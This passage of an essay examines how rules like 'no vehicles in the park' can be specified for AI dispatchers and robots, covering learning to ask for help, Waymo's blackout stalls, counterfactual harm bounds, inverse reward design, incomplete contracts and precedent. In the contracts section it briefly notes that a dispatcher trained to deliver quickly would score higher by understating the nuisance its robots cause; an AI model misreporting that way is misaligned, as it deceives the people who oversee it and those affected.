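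Delay helped to end both experiments. The dispatcher can send its question in a fraction of a second, which removes the time a letter took to reach Berlin or Paris, but people still need time to think. A remote operator can say within seconds whether a bus has its lights on, but the council may need weeks to decide whether walking robots belong in the park, because it has to hear from residents and the delivery company. The people who can answer quickly usually have no authority to change the rule, so delay remains a problem for questions about what the rule should mean.

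The other objections apply more directly. An operator who is blamed for mistakes but never for asking will refer too many questions, as the French judges could. The council would also be ruling on a dispute that has already begun. The dispatcher could leave out the supplier's name, as a Prussian judge had to, but that won't help much if only one company in the city uses walking robots.

### When asking for help is enough

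Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of referral, in which a learning system, or agent, can ask a mentor what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can make irreparable errors, which they call catastrophes. At each of T steps, the agent observes a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do. The goal is for the agent to end up avoiding catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor, while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

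The paper first proves that an agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the next. The agent can't ask about most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up.

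The positive result needs extra assumptions. The mentor must follow a fixed policy, which belongs to a known family of policies simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable. The agent must also be able to apply an answer from one situation to similar ones, which Plaut and colleagues call "local generalization":

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is an earlier one, and m gives the mentor's action in each. The function μ gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe on this step, and L is a constant. If the mentor let a robot through with a 20-kilogram load, letting it through with 21 kilograms should be nearly as safe.

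The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers and proposes an action at each step. It then looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the most similar one is still too different from the current situation, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it usually takes the proposed action, but it occasionally asks at random to keep learning. The random questions keep its mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

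Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that also have a job to do, in surroundings where some moves can't be undone. On average, the agent's performance per step approaches the mentor's. If the situations stay within a bounded range, the number of questions grows no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the share of steps with a question falls at least as fast as:

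T^(−1/(2n+2))

This decline is slow if describing a situation takes many numbers. The table shows how much longer a run must be to halve the bound on the share of questions.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Increase in run length that halves the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 times |
| 2 | 64 times |
| 5 | 4,096 times |
| 10 | about 4.2 million times |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that starting the agent with existing data could improve the bound considerably. They also note that their algorithm needs a perfect way to detect unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

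The assumptions fit some of the city's questions better than others. A powered wheelchair and a small delivery buggy may have the same weight, speed and number of wheels, yet the council might admit the first and exclude the second. If breaking the rule counts as a catastrophe, local generalization fails when the machines are described only by those features. Plaut and colleagues would reply, correctly, that a better description would place the two far apart, but the agent's measure of similarity would have to reflect the difference before anyone asked about it.

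The bigger difficulty is that the theorem assumes the mentor has an answer for every situation from the start. The council has no such policy for walking robots, and may form one only because it is asked. It might also answer differently after an election. And because the guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, an agent that copied the Michigan operator's answer about the school bus would count as a success.

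There may also be nobody to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) presents a cautious algorithm for an agent that has no mentor and faces irreparable losses. Its guarantee applies when situations come from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover the arrival of a new kind of machine.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's designers had foreseen dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat them as four-way stops, but may occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller outages.

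This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests for confirmation surged. The remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo's data show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (2026). The company told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some cars stopped more than once. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had blocked emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo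 stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

The rule about dark signals had no open texture, because the designers knew what a dark signal was and what a car should do at one. But they had not prepared for a large number of cars sending questions about them to people at the same time.

### Why a whole fleet asks at once

If 15 people answer questions from a fleet of 600 cars and each answer takes half a minute, they can answer 30 questions a minute. The ratio of one person to 40 cars is close to that in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which gives about 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars. The other numbers in this example are invented.

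On an ordinary day each car asks one question an hour, so the fleet asks 10 a minute. If the questions arise independently, the fleet will ask 30 or more in a minute about once every eight years, so the staffing looks more than adequate.

Then the power fails. Each car now reaches a dark signal after five minutes of driving and sends a question about it, so at first 120 questions arrive every minute and the queue grows by 90 a minute. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new questions. With 600 cars and 30 answers a minute, each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and waits at a junction for the other 15, so about 450 of the 600 cars are standing still at any moment.

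The company would need at least 55 people to prevent this, nearly four times the 15 it has. It could also have the cars ask less often. If they asked at only one dark signal in ten, the 15 people could keep up, but the queue would start to build at about one in four.

The estimate for an ordinary day was wrong because it assumed that the cars get confused independently. They all run the same software, so an event that confuses one car is likely to confuse every car that encounters it. Human drivers differ more, and they don't need anyone's permission to cross a junction. The city's dispatcher could face the same problem with a new kind of machine if a supplier delivered 200 walking robots on a Monday morning.

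When hundreds of cars need help with the same question, though, one answer may be enough for all of them. After the power cut, Waymo began to send its whole fleet information about outages, so that the cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively. This is much cheaper than hiring four times as many people. But a mistake in a message to the fleet affects every car that relies on it, rather than just one car, as with a mistaken "No" about a school bus.

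People at the scene can also help, if the cars understand them. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 for a software update because of problems with manually controlled junctions and closed freeway lanes.

### Which decisions should stay with people

Better AI could shorten the queue by answering more of the questions itself, but Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that this would be a mistake for some tasks, even if they involve only reading and typing. Li thinks people should lead such tasks, with AI in a supporting role. *Metis* is a Greek word for practical knowledge that depends on context.

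Li lists five features that make a task hard to automate: "normative open texture", an idea Li takes from Hart; the need for a particular person to take responsibility for the outcome; irreversible consequences; difficult human relationships; and opponents who adapt to what the system does. Li also distinguishes missing information from conflicting interpretations of the same information. More data helps when information is missing, but people have to work out conflicting interpretations among themselves. The question about the robot is mostly about conflicting interpretations.

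The weakest part of Li's argument is the forecast, based on social theory, that larger models will not overcome these obstacles. A model that had read every council debate might well predict the council's decision about the robot better than the park manager could.

The point about responsibility would still stand, because even a correct prediction of what the council would decide is not a decision by the council. Residents can demand reasons from councillors and vote them out. The council may also change its mind as it hears the arguments, so there may be no settled view for a model to predict.

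Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone deliberates. The human operator who answered "No" about the school bus was responding to a single yes-or-no question from a distance. If the city wants human judgement, it has to give the people judging enough time and information, which makes delays longer.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on what waiting costs. Li draws on work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that there is value in keeping a choice open when an action can't be undone and more information may arrive. A simple version of the comparison is to wait if

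p × H > D

where p is the chance that acting now would cause harm, H is the size of the harm, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring somebody on its delivery, and the city values such an injury at £100,000. The expected harm is £10. If a late parcel costs £5, the robot should wait.

At a dark junction D can be much larger, because a stopped car may hold up a fire engine, and nobody can undo the damage done while it waits. That favours letting the cars proceed under a rule people have approved in advance, such as the four-way stop rule. People then keep control of the rule without having to confirm every use of it. This works for dark traffic lights because somebody anticipated them.

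No such rule covers walking robots yet, so the council will have to discuss them at its next meeting. Until then, the park manager can keep the robot out or let it in for the morning. To choose sensibly, the manager needs to know why the council banned vehicles.

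## Writing the rule's purpose into the specification

The park manager looks up the council's minutes and finds two reasons for the ban: children should be able to run about without getting hurt, and the park should stay quiet. This suggests a way to avoid arguing about whether a walking robot is a vehicle. The engineers could replace "vehicle" in the specification with these aims, so that the dispatcher has to prove that a delivery will not hurt or disturb anyone.

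### Fuller's truck

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued against Hart that nobody can apply a rule without some idea of its purpose. In his example, patriots want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens think it would be an eyesore and cite the park's ban on vehicles. A truck is as standard a vehicle as a car, so Hart's account seems to put it in the core of the word's meaning, yet Fuller doubted that the word could decide whether the ban applied.

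Fuller thought the case of a car looks easy only because every likely purpose of the rule gives the same answer. A noisy car has to stay out whether the council wanted quiet or safety, so nobody needs to find out which it was. He also imagined a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. has fallen asleep sitting upright. Another man has settled in for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger would really be unfaithful to the law.

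Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, defends deciding cases by a rule's words. He points out that the truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle, since a memorial bed of poppies would raise no question under the rule. So "vehicle" must have a meaning that people grasp before they ask what the rule is for. Schauer grants that following the words will sometimes produce a bad result, but a legal system may accept this to keep judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting rules to suit their own, possibly mistaken, view of the best outcome.

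American courts have sometimes overridden a law's wording and sometimes followed it even when the result was expensive. In 1889 New York's highest court stopped a man from inheriting from the grandfather he had killed, although the wording of the law on wills entitled him to the money. In 1978 the Supreme Court protected the habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish, at a cost of millions of dollars because the wording of the Endangered Species Act required it. Schauer reports that Hart later conceded that a legal system could use purpose instead of wording to define a rule's core.

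The argument for following a rule's wording is even stronger when a machine applies the rule. Schauer describes a driver taking his family to a picnic in a pickup truck, who turns around when he sees the sign banning vehicles from the park. He doesn't need to know what the council was worried about. The dispatcher can similarly prove in two lines that a handcart is not a vehicle, without predicting anything. It would need a model of everyone in the park to prove that the handcart will hurt nobody, and whoever writes that model gains much of the power that Schauer wanted to keep from officials.

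But Fuller's account of easy cases explains why the robot is a hard case. It is quiet but weighs 300 kilograms, so one of the council's aims favours letting it in and the other favours keeping it out.

### Comparing the robot with doing nothing

The specification in Dalrymple's thesis that compares an AI controller with doing nothing names an aim and no kind of machine. In slightly simplified notation, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), an early version of the thesis, states it as:

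E_ω [ ∃v: Harmed(v, AIController, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, DoNothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one way of filling in everything the designers don't know, such as the weather and where people walk. The world model runs twice with the same ω, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The bracketed condition is true if at least one person v comes to harm in the first run but not in the second. E_ω averages over all the possibilities, so the formula requires the probability of harming somebody who would otherwise have been fine to stay below one in 10,000.

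Suppose the city's model contains 100,000 equally likely mornings. On 12 of them somebody gets hurt while the robot makes its delivery, but on five of those the person would have slipped on the ice anyway. That leaves seven mornings, a probability of 0.00007, so the robot may go, and nobody has to decide whether it is a vehicle. If there were four more such mornings, it would have to stay in the depot.

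The second run keeps the robot from being blamed for the ice. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened must violate basic intuitions in some scenarios. They also show that standard learning algorithms, which can't reason about what would have happened otherwise, are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their environment.

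The comparison has odd results of its own, though. If the robot knocks over a jogger who would have collided with a cyclist ten seconds later and broken the same wrist, the injury isn't counted. A robot that brings a defibrillator too late doesn't violate the rule, because the patient would have died anyway. If it arrives in time to save the patient but injures a bystander on the way, the injury counts but the rescue doesn't. The limit also needs a time period. If it applies to each delivery and the robot makes 50 a day, the robot could injure someone in the city about every 200 days without breaking the rule.

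The formula also uses the word "Harmed" without defining it. Dalrymple's later version of the thesis uses "Injured" as its example instead and cites work by Joseph Halpern and colleagues on quantifying harm. Ammann's 2026 revision still includes a bound on harmful outcomes relative to doing nothing. "Injured" is narrower than "harmed" and probably easier to apply, but it is hardly less open than "vehicle". A broken wrist is an injury, but a panic attack may or may not be one. An official can inspect the robot, whereas the dispatcher has to apply "injured" to a person in a predicted future.

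The city's specification already forbade injuries when the guide dog bolted, but this didn't help because the world model included only injuries caused by collisions. A stated purpose can cover a case the drafters didn't anticipate, but only if the world model can represent how that purpose might fail.

### When the aims conflict

After the accident, the engineers replace the ultrasonic range-finders and consider a beeper to warn people who can't see the robot coming. In their model, the beeper cuts the risk of injury per delivery from 7 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Everybody within 50 metres of the robot would also hear it throughout its trip through the park.

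They could set a separate limit for each aim, say 10 injuries per 100,000 deliveries and 50 decibels. The silent robot would pass, and the beeping one, which is safer, would fail for being too loud. They could instead add the two aims together, but then somebody would have to decide how many decibels an avoided injury is worth, and the minutes don't include a figure. This is Hart's indeterminacy of aim again, and writing down the purpose doesn't remove it, because the council has never had to compare the two aims.

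Councillors may vote for the same rule for different reasons. One may want quiet, another cleaner air, and a third an attractive park. Fuller's truck would not bother the first two unless someone started the engine, but the third might agree with the citizens who call it an eyesore. Measuring each aim with an instrument would not settle much either. A limit of 50 decibels is precise, but a brass band would break it and a whining motor might not, so the number is another proxy for what people mean by quiet.

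Fuller could rightly reply that judges cope with these problems. They choose between purposes and give their reasons to people who can appeal. An engineer who turns a purpose into a formula also chooses between purposes, but does so once, in advance, for every machine that uses the formula.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

A more modest way to use a rule's purpose is to keep the written rule but not treat it as final. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the written rule is a reward function, which gives a robot a score for each outcome. The paper proposes that the robot treat this function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

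"Inverse Reward Design" describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps with dirt, grass and targets. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava, which Alice never thought of. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight into it.

The robot should notice that her reward function would have looked just as good to her if she hated lava as if she didn't mind it, because her test maps had none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a probability:

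P(written reward | true reward, test maps) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true score of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the test maps, and β reflects how good a designer Alice is. Two possible true rewards that differ only in how they score lava have the same V, so the reward she wrote is equally good evidence for both.

Suppose the robot is left with three equally likely possibilities: crossing a cell of lava scores −50, 0, or +50 points. Crossing a cell of dirt scores −1. The robot can cross three cells of dirt and two of lava, or go around the lava over nine cells of dirt.

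| Route | Lava costs 50 | Lava costs nothing | Lava earns 50 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −103 | −3 | +97 | −3 | −103 |
| Round by the dirt | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximises its average score drives into the lava, even though it has an estimate of its own uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make their robot choose the route with the highest worst-case score, which goes around the lava.

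They tested this on small simulated maps that were 5 percent lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it could sense each type of terrain directly. It also did well when it received only a list of 50 numbers for each cell, with no indication that lava existed. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target. The city's photograph classifier likewise sorts machines into categories before the verifier receives any information about them.

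This idea would have helped with the two-wheel definition. Half of the 4,096 definitions that fitted the familiar machines classified the cargo robot as a vehicle, so a system that treated the written definition as evidence would have reported that the definition gave no guidance about the robot. The verifier instead returned a valid proof. The system would need only a record of which machines the engineers had in mind, which they could easily keep.

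The method has limits, some of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The cautious robot would avoid even good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The true aim, or something close to it, must be among the possibilities the robot considers, so if none of the city's features mentions sound, no candidate definition will rule out ultrasound. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that designers make independent errors, but the city's engineers all think of wheels and so are likely to make the same ones.

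This kind of caution also needs a baseline, because the zero point of a score is arbitrary and a worst case is only bad compared with something. If the robot compares every plan with staying where it is, it tends to stay put when unsure. In the trials, the baseline that worked best was the robot's normal behaviour on Alice's test maps, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation. The engineers who have to define "DoNothing" face much the same choice.

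Later work mostly gathered more evidence from the designer. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and inferred one common aim from all of them. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot asks the designer to compare candidate rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists several ways of being cautious, some of which need a baseline. Questions help when the designer already has an answer, but the council would have to work one out.

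### Contracts that name payoffs

Economists have long studied contracts that don't cover everything that later happens. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side would expect a delivery if a hurricane had destroyed the crop. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers can't think of every case, they stop searching because it takes too much effort, and current training methods can't achieve some of what they want. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

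*Law Informs Code* (2022) notes that people can write complete contracts for very simple financial agreements, but agrees that training never covers every situation an AI will meet. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify a reward for each.

In 1999 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that such gaps may matter less than they seem to. People who can't describe a future event may still know what it could be worth to them. They can then write a contract about payoffs, with a procedure for reporting them once the event has happened.

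A simplified version for the park shows how such a procedure works. The city and the delivery company have never heard of walking robots, so their contract doesn't mention them. It lets the company use any new machine that earns the company more than it costs residents. When the robot arrives, the city reports that it would cost residents £150 a day. The company thinks the true figure is £50 and challenges the report. The city pays a fine and is then offered £100 a day to let the robot in. If the true cost is £50, the city is better off accepting, which reveals that it exaggerated. If the true cost is £150, the city refuses, and the company pays a heavy penalty for a false challenge. Because both sides can predict this, the city reports honestly and the company doesn't challenge.

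The result holds only under demanding conditions. Both sides must know in advance which payoffs are possible and how likely each one is. Once the event happens, both must observe it, know what it is worth to the other, and be able to describe it. They must also be able to work out the consequences of each possible lie. Finally, they must be unable to renegotiate the procedure later or, in one version of the result, be risk-averse.

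Many economists find it strange that people could be unable to imagine an event and yet know the odds of every value it might have. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in the same year with a model in which the parties can't rule out renegotiation. In that model, the parties' best contract becomes hardly better than no contract as the situation grows more complex. Philippe Aghion and colleagues later showed that a slight doubt about what the other side knows can be enough to make the parties lie again.

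A further problem in the park is that neither the guide dog's owner nor most of the residents are parties to the contract. The city also can't report what quiet is worth to it until the council has decided. A fine won't deter an AI system unless its designers have given it a reason to avoid fines. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI should in principle share its designer's goal, but that the AI and the designer are in conflict as soon as the written reward differs from what people want. A dispatcher trained to deliver quickly, for example, would score higher by understating the nuisance its robots cause.

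Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a different lesson from human contracts, which work despite their gaps because courts and shared customs supply unwritten terms, such as an exception for hurricanes. They want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in the same way. A dispatcher with that ability would know that an ambulance may enter the park in an emergency. It would get less help in deciding whether to admit walking robots, because no custom about them exists yet.

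### Whether harm is too uncertain to specify

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims a much more general result, that no specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Pick a case at random and let O be the true answer to the question of whether it is harmful. If half of all cases are harmful, the entropy H(O) is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. The mutual information between the truth and a specification is the number of bits of that uncertainty that the specification removes. Young writes I for the specification as well as for mutual information, and the theorem is:

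I(O; I) < H(O)

No specification can remove all uncertainty about harm. The proof sketch has two steps. First, harm is defined outside the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. Second, a perfect specification would completely determine what counts as harm, which contradicts the first step.

A standard identity shows how much the first step assumes:

I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I)

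The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the specification's answer is known. The theorem therefore holds exactly when some uncertainty remains, meaning that the specification is incomplete. The proof was supposed to establish this incompleteness, but the only reason given for it is that harm is external.

The theorem can fail even when a rule is external to the specification. Suppose a by-law bans machines over 100 kilograms, half of all machines weigh more than that, and the engineers copy the limit into their specification. The by-law and the specification then give the same result for every machine, so both sides of the inequality equal 1 bit and the theorem is false. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, adds the condition that H(O) is greater than zero and appeals to the data processing inequality, under which processing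 a signal can't add information about its source. This shows that I(O; I) can't exceed H(O), but not that the two can't be equal.

A better argument is that if people who know every fact about a case still give different answers, no formula that takes only those facts as input can agree with all of them. This is correct, but it assumes that the word has something like open texture. Entropy doesn't prove that assumption, and H(O) doesn't measure open texture. In the by-law example, H(O) is 1 bit even though nobody disagrees about anything. Young proposes to estimate H(O) from human disagreement, which confuses how often harm occurs with how often people dispute it. Young does acknowledge that the assumptions about external reference are open to challenge.

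Even if the theorem were sound, it wouldn't show that specifications can't keep people safe. Young suggests grading systems by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), where a higher figure means better alignment. A specification that gets every answer backwards scores a perfect 1, because anyone can recover the right answers by reversing its answers. A specification that forbids everything scores 0, even though a dispatcher that follows it will never run anyone over. A specification is safe as long as it never approves a harmful action, even if it wrongly forbids any number of harmless ones.

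### Conditions stricter than safety requires

A drafter can use that asymmetry by choosing a conservative condition, such as the ban on everything with a motor, which is meant to be sufficient for safety but is stricter than necessary. Young similarly recommends building physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach into its hardware, and compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, whatever the software commands.

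The city could limit kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. Suppose the engineers are confident that a bump at 10 joules, the energy of a 20-kilogram cart moving at 1 metre per second, won't injure anyone, and the city sets the limit there. The cargo robot, at 300 kilograms and 1.5 metres per second, has about 338 joules. It would have to slow to about 0.26 metres per second to meet the limit, and a 600-metre path would take it 39 minutes instead of less than seven.

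"Kilogram" and "metre per second" leave far less room for argument than "vehicle" or "harm", although someone must still decide whether a machine's load counts towards its mass. A limit on mass and speed also works for machines nobody has anticipated, because how hard a machine hits someone depends on its mass and speed. That is a good reason to choose conditions closely tied to the cause of an injury, rather than features such as the number of wheels.

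To prove that such a condition is sufficient to guarantee nobody will get hurt, the engineers would need a formal definition of "hurt" and a complete model of how people get hurt, both of which they hoped to avoid. Without that proof, the claim of sufficiency rests on their judgement about the injuries they thought of. For example, a small, slow cart with ultrasonic range-finders would pass the energy test, but the ultrasound might still make a guide dog bolt and injure its owner.

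A cautious system refuses some useful actions. Suppose the dispatcher proposes 10,000 park deliveries a year, of which ten would injure somebody. The figures below are invented, with each injury counted as a £100,000 loss.

| Condition for entry | Deliveries refused | Injuries | Yearly cost if a refusal costs £5 | Yearly cost if a refusal costs £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
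| At most 10 joules | 3,000 | 1 | £115,000 | £250,000 |
| No motor | 8,000 | 0 | £40,000 | £400,000 |
| Nothing may enter | 10,000 | 0 | £50,000 | £500,000 |

If the parcels are ordinary shopping, the ban on motors is the best option, and even closing the park to deliveries is better than the energy limit. If they are mostly medicine and each refusal counts as ten times the loss, the energy limit is the best of the four. So the drafters can't tell how cautious to be without knowing what the refused deliveries are worth, which again depends on what the city wants. The calculations also leave out harm caused by the refusals, since a parcel that can't cross the park may go by van past a school instead.

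The engineers could handle a conflict of aims with similar caution. Before admitting a machine automatically, they could require proof that it satisfies every aim the council might have had, such as quiet, safety and clean air. A handcart would pass. The cargo robot would fail on safety, and the dispatcher could then tell the park manager which aim it failed and ask whether to admit it. The manager could let the robot in if it was carrying insulin but not if it was carrying shoes.

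## Settling the case and revising the specification

The council votes at its next meeting to keep the cargo robot out. According to the minutes, a powered machine weighing 300 kilograms could badly injure a child, and most councillors think that risk matters more than convenient deliveries.

Suppliers will offer other new machines, and the engineers still want to know which of them the vote covers. They also have to repair a definition that includes the robot, and any proofs that rely on that definition.

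### What one decision settles

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts follow earlier decisions in similar cases. Similarity is hard to define, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. The philosopher John Horty, developing a proposal by Grant Lamond, argues that a decision binds later courts by ranking reasons. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as gradually producing a shared ranking of reasons, rather than making and modifying rules.

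Heydari and Leowald illustrate the model with Hart's park. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians. The court considered these facts more important than the recreational use of mopeds.

| Machine | Reason to exclude | Reason to admit | What a later court may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor scooter | Motor and dangerous speed | Recreation | It must exclude the scooter |
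| Child's tricycle | None | Recreation | It must admit the tricycle |
| Ambulance | Motor and dangerous speed | Emergency | It may decide either way |

To admit the scooter, a court would have to rank recreation above danger, which would contradict the moped decision. Nothing about the tricycle could justify banning it. No court has yet weighed danger against emergencies, so the court that hears the ambulance case is free to decide either way, and its decision will bind later courts.

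More generally, let U be the reasons a court relies on and V all the reasons on the losing side. The decision then establishes that:

V′ < U′ whenever V′ ⊆ V and U ⊆ U′

Here < means "ranks below" and ⊆ means "is contained in". The ranking still holds if the winning side gains reasons or the losing side loses some. A later court may decide as it likes unless its decision would rank the same reasons in the opposite order. The moped decision requires the scooter to stay out, whatever "vehicle" means in ordinary speech, so the model does not need Hart's core of settled meaning.

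The moped decision didn't settle the cargo robot's case, because the robot moves at walking pace. The robot's weight was a new reason to exclude it, and its usefulness for deliveries was a new reason to admit it, so the council could decide either way. Now that the council has ranked weight above deliveries, it must also exclude a 350-kilogram delivery robot from another supplier. If that robot were carrying a defibrillator to a patient, the council could again decide either way.

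A computer could apply this model. Heydari and Leowald point out that a finite search can check a set of precedents for contradictions, a task suited to the solvers that already check formal rules. But they base their own design on rules because they expect rules to work better for training language models. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) builds Horty's logic into an AI system. The system holds a general set of reasons and priorities and derives a smaller model from them for each situation it observes.

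The dispatcher could then get one of three answers (admit, exclude or undecided) and treat "undecided" as a refusal until somebody rules on the case. This would improve on the two-wheel definition, which gave the robot the same answer as a handcart. But somebody still has to enter each machine's reasons, and a form with boxes for speed, weight and noise has no place for ultrasound. "Heavy" also needs a boundary, because the council's vote on a 300-kilogram machine doesn't settle whether a 90-kilogram robot is heavy enough for the same reason to apply.

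### Asking about cases in advance

The council could have debated walking robots before one arrived if somebody had suggested the example. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) proposes a way to produce such examples when the public helps write principles for AI. Anthropic has already tried public drafting, with about 1,000 American adults submitting more than 1,100 statements and casting over 38,000 votes, according to He and colleagues. But people who vote for "fairness" may mean quite different things by it.

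In Caputo's proposal, a language model generates concrete applications of the principle a person chooses, and the person marks the ones that match what they meant. Researchers then look for cases on which people with different principles agree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, two residents might both want the robot kept out, one to protect children and the other because walking machines spoil the view. The council can keep it out without settling which reason is better.

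Researchers at the University of Washington suggested a related method in *Case Repositories* (2023). They collect questions that people might ask an AI system, and experts identify the features that would change the right answer. A language model then varies those features to make new cases, and members of the public judge those cases. In one example, a mobile game company wanted a legal strategy, and the experts said their preferred reply might change if many of the players were minors.

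The city could start with the cargo robot and vary its weight from 20 to 300 kilograms. If most residents admitted it at 60 kilograms and excluded it at 80, the council would have a much better basis for setting a weight limit. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes how to use such a collection of cases to decide new ones. Whoever decides a new case retrieves similar past cases, selects the ones that apply, and bases the judgment on them instead of on abstract guidelines.

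Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, welcomes this work but points out that the cases vary only in the features the experts thought of. Nobody can fully predict which similarities a model will rely on when it applies the cases to a new situation, and collecting enough examples to cover almost every possibility would be impractical. Caputo, who now works with the Washington team, suggests that the public should also debate which similarities matter, and that models should learn from people's reasons as well as their verdicts.

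Caputo's own proposal has a weakness that matters more for unanticipated cases, which is that language models tend to produce typical examples. A model illustrating "no vehicles in the park" may list many cars and vans but no machine with legs. Caputo acknowledges that it is unclear how to make the examples cover a word's whole range of possible meanings.

### Whether the doubt runs out

Heydari and Leowald promise a full proof only for questions that leave no room for judgement, but they expect the number of such questions to grow as decisions add to the ranking of reasons. For example, it was once open whether growing marijuana for personal medical use counts as "economic" activity under the *Lopez* test, but lower courts now have to follow the Supreme Court's ruling on it in *Gonzales v. Raich*.

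Waismann's argument suggests that the doubt never ends, because new kinds of case keep arriving. A count shows how both can be right. Suppose the city recognizes three reasons to exclude a machine (it is fast, heavy or noisy) and three to admit it (it serves recreation, deliveries or emergencies). A combination of reasons is contested if it includes at least one from each side, so there are 7 × 7 = 49 contested combinations.

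| What has happened | Contested combinations | Settled by precedent | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions yet | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| The court excludes the moped | 49 | 4 | 45 |
| The council excludes the cargo robot | 49 | 8 | 41 |
| Somebody then raises a new reason to admit machines | 105 | 8 | 97 |
| Somebody instead raises a new reason to exclude them | 105 | 16 | 89 |

The moped decision settles the four combinations in which the machine is fast and recreation is the only reason to admit it, whether or not the machine is also heavy or noisy. Decisions in harder cases settle more combinations. If the council excluded a machine for its speed even though it served recreation, deliveries and emergencies, that decision would settle 28 of the 49.

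Then somebody proposes a machine that helps disabled visitors get around the park. Access is a new reason to admit machines, and it raises the number of open combinations from 41 to 97, which is more than were open before anybody had decided a case. A new reason to exclude machines, such as ultrasound that frightens guide dogs, leaves fewer combinations open because it can't weaken a decision to exclude.

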